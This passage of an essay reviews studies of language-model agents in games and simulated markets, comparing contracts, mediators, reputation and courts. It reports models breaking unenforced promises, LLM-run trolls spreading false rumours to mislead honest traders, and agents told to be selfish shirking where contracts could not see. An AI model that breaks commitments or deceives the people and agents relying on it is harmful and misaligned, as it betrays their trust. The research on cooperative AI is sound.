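Ann can do better by promising instead to pay Bob 2 if she cooperates, and 1.1 if she defects while he cooperates. Bob now knows that she will defect, because having to pay him 2 makes cooperating worse for her than defecting. He gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates, and Ann ends up with 5 − 1.1 = 3.9. Bob could do the same to her, so the original pair of promises is not an equilibrium.

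Ann's trick is profitable only if greed is greater than fear, because she pays Bob just enough to overcome his fear and keeps the rest of what she gains by exploiting him. In the original matrix, greed and fear are both 1, so she would get 2.9 instead of 3, and the promises can hold. The failure depends on the payoffs, a condition that the summary by Tewolde and colleagues leaves out.

Requiring both players to accept a single contract stops Ann from keeping Bob's promise while replacing her own. If she refuses to sign, neither promise binds and both players defect, so she signs because she gets 3 instead of 1. A bad equilibrium remains, because a player who expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing. *Alternate contracts for side payments* considers another remedy, in which two players take turns making offers, and reports that this is more efficient, in a certain sense, than the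 simultaneous promises that Jackson and Wilkie analysed.

### From learning programs to language models

Researchers tried both devices on learning programs before trying them on language models. Ivanov and colleagues (2023) proposed a mediator that learns to improve the players' total welfare. Haupt and colleagues (2024) let programs agree on payments before playing. Tewolde and colleagues note that some versions of these contracts rule out every inefficient equilibrium but can divide the gains very unequally. The Cooperative AI Foundation's online course unit *Cooperative Infrastructure* uses the Ivanov and Haupt papers as examples of centralised infrastructure. It warns that such solutions need someone who controls the environment, and that whoever controls it may not want to promote cooperation.

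In *CoopEval*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tewolde and colleagues compared these two devices with repetition and reputation. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the trust game between an investor and a trustee, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between $2 and $5. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, but the lower claimant gets a $2 bonus and the other loses $2. Each player therefore wants to claim slightly less than the other, which leads both down to $2.

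The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played in every possible combination, three times each, and made over 50,000 decisions in total. The devices worked as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds.
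- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Each model proposes a plan for a mediator, and the models vote on which to use. Each then decides whether to delegate.
- **Contracts.** Each model proposes a set of payments, and the models vote in the same way. The winning contract takes effect only if every player accepts it.

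Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these can support cooperation in theory, though for reputation the full result covers only the version with longer histories. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, then under each device the players can obtain that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, provided repeated games are likely enough to continue. The proof uses strategies like the grim trigger, with the original equilibrium as the punishment. But the theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If everyone defects whatever happens and rejects any contract, nobody can gain by changing plans alone.

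The table shows average welfare on a scale from 0 (everybody defects) to 1 (everybody cooperates). The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

| Device | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer histories | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | not tested |
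| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Each device can support full cooperation in theory, so these gaps mostly reflect how well the models used the devices. Longer histories seem to have confused the models. With reputation, they even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Contracts did better than mediation largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 with mediation, and no model learned during selection, so selection raised welfare partly by removing models that used the device badly.

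A group often needed only one good proposal, and in all but two combinations of device and game, at least one proposal had every participant's approval between 70 and 90 per cent of the time. The models' proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94 per cent of the time in the public goods game, but in the trust game most models did this only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

Contracts also moved money between the models. Gemini without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned an average of 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. A contract can therefore bring the group close to its best total while some members get much less than others.

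The experimenters guaranteed enforcement with a program that carried out each mediator's plan and transferred every payment without mistakes or fees. The experiment therefore tests whether models can write and join good agreements when they have no reason to doubt the mediator or the court.

### Contracts in code and in words

The wording of a contract also matters. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) found this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, where they let language models negotiate their own terms. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares. One has red chips and the other blue, and each must pay a chip of the right colour to enter a square. They can promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforces these promises. Across six models, players broke them 32 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 1 per cent for Claude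 Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

Before moving, players could also agree on a contract specifying which squares each would pay for. In one version, a program stored the terms and made the payments automatically. In another, a second language model reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the contract covered the move. On boards where neither player could reach the goal alone, both reached it in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded contract and 46 per cent with a contract in ordinary language.

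Judging errors probably don't explain this last result, because Wyse and colleagues found the judge's rulings highly accurate. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares a game, but the players needed 4, so they had to arrange more help during the game. With contracts in ordinary language, they accepted only half as many of these extra arrangements, and when they refused one, they usually said the contract made it unnecessary. They seem to have relied on contracts that didn't cover all the squares they needed.

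On boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player therefore had little reason to sign. The models usually signed anyway, but an agent that cared more about its own score might refuse. Most models played each board only once with each kind of contract, always against a copy of themselves.

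### A market under eight sets of rules

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared mediators and contracts with sanctions, courts and a central regulator. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce one of the goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or defect by taking the other side's goods and delivering nothing.

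All the agents could talk, and their prompts told them to care only about their own utility. Ng and Shen also added "trolls", simple programs that always defected. Four joined at round 51, four more at round 101 and another eight at round 151. The table shows the average utility of the honest agents, added up over the rounds.

| Rules | How they work | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
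| Mediator | Guarantees delivery if both sides delegate the trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents can cut links to defectors and request new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | No formal rules | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Anyone who breaks a signed contract pays the victim 6 | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | A program publishes a score for each agent | 283 | 1,105 |
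| Court | Complaining costs 1; a guilty agent loses 5 and the victim gets 3 | 206 | 852 |
| Sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Four of the seven formal rules did worse than talk alone. Ng and Shen explain the failure of sanctions by second-order free riding. But if nobody had paid for punishment, the market should have done about as well as it did with talk alone, and it did 43 per cent worse. They say the court failed because its fee and its penalty for false complaints deterred victims, but a court that nobody used should also have left the market doing about as well as with talk alone. The trolls can't be the main cause either, because both markets were far behind before the first troll arrived. The agents may have wasted money on punishment or become too cautious to trade.

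Contracts did much worse in this market than in *CoopEval*, where the players voted once and then made a single decision. Here the two sides had to negotiate and sign a separate contract for each trade. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts available and 12,563 with talk alone, and they broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due. The fixed penalty may also have been too low for large trades. An agent that withholds three units and exchanges them for goods worth 9 still profits after paying a penalty of 6.

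Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it afterwards. But the governance program, adapted from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' automated enforcer, also punishes after the fact, and it came third. The two worst systems charged agents to use them, while the mediator was free and never failed. A fairer test would charge for mediation or pay the court's costs from a common fund.

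The ranking is uncertain because each set of rules had only one run. Ng and Shen later attacked the mediated market with trolls run by language models. Their first attack raised honest agents' utility by 14 per cent, nearly as much as the mediator's 15 per cent lead over choice of partners. They attribute the rise to extra trading. The most damaging attack reduced utility by 13 per cent. Its trolls made tempting offers and spread rumours about real trades, such as that a partner was saving his best prices for somebody else. An agent could check that the trade had happened but not what the partner intended.

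### What a contract cannot see

Ng and Shen cite a theorem on the limits of what any such rules can achieve, from *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the observation that nobody can write a contract for every future situation. For example, two firms might agree to build software together when no court can tell whether either has done its best.

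In their model, the world can be in various states, and the best joint action may differ between them. A mechanism can't distinguish some of these states, so it must apply the same rule to all of them. Let *W*<sub>best</sub>(ω) be the highest total welfare possible in state ω, and *W*<sub>eq</sub>(*M*, ω) the highest that selfish players can reach in a Nash equilibrium under mechanism *M*. The theorem states that, for every mechanism the designer could use,

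E[*W*<sub>best</sub>(ω) − *W*<sub>eq</sub>(*M*, ω)] > 0,

where E is the average over all states. Some welfare is therefore always lost.

The theorem assumes what Huang and colleagues call strict incontractibility, which means that under every available mechanism there is a positive probability of states in which no best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because selfish players lose welfare in those states and can't make up the loss in others, where they can do no better than the best outcome. The guaranteed loss may be tiny. Huang and colleagues show only that it is at least the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest possible shortfall. If these are 1 per cent and 2 units, the guaranteed loss is 0.02 units.

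It therefore matters when the assumption is true. A mechanism that can't distinguish between states may still work perfectly. For example, the regulator who charges the factory for its damage to the fishery doesn't need to know the factory's costs. If making *x* units costs *x*²/2 in one state and *x*² in another, the same charge leads the factory to produce the best output in each state, 6 units in the first and 4 in the second.

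Huang and colleagues give two conditions under which the assumption does hold in a strict dilemma, where defection is dominant. One is that the evidence looks the same whether or not a player has defected, so an enforcer is no more likely to fine defectors than cooperators. The other is that the largest possible penalty or reward is smaller than the temptation to defect, as when an offender owns too little to pay an adequate fine.

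These limits are real, but they don't apply to every incomplete contract. If lazy work makes a visible fault even slightly more likely, a large enough penalty for faults can deter it, provided the firm can pay. Huang and colleagues accept that their result fails if contracts are complete or payments are unlimited. Their preprint claims that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, while the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* claims this of no "common" mechanism. Neither wording makes clear how much the result depends on contracts being incomplete and payments being limited.

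In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more general objection to theories of incomplete contracts. People who can't describe future events may still be able to predict what those events could be worth to them. They can then write a contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the details later, as long as they can commit not to renegotiate it. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists doubt whether people can make such a commitment or foresee so much.

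Huang and colleagues propose building prosocial agents, which care about everyone's payoffs as well as their own. If such agents know which outcome is best and give enough weight to the group's payoffs, that outcome becomes an equilibrium without any contract. To test this, they gave language models a prisoner's dilemma in which each player also chose between high and low effort. A contract could depend on whether a player cooperated but not on effort. The table shows how often five models reached the best joint outcome.

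| | Told to be selfish | Given neither instruction | Told to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Contract that nobody enforces | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Contract enforced by a program | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

With an enforced contract, the selfish agents cooperated 82 per cent of the time, but often with low effort. This fits the theory, since they shirked in ways the contract could not prevent. The success of the prosocial agents is less informative, because they were instructed to pursue the same total that the experimenters measured.

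Huang and colleagues conclude that agents must be prosocial by design. But the models in the middle column, which apparently received no instruction about whose payoffs to pursue, reached the best outcome in almost nine out of ten games once they had a contract. Enforcing the contract did not improve on this. Writing down a shared aim seems to have been enough for these models, perhaps because they tend to follow the documents they are given.

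A contract can also fail when it could in principle cover everything. Huang and colleagues had models share a fishery that recovered at a known rate. The models could have written a rule for the best sustainable catch, but they often set the limit far too low. They revised clearly wasteful enforced contracts in only 12 per cent of the rounds when they could have.

A single selfish agent can exploit prosocial agents and cause their group to collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might inspect one another's code before working together. Each agent would then need a reliable way to check that its partner was running the inspected code.
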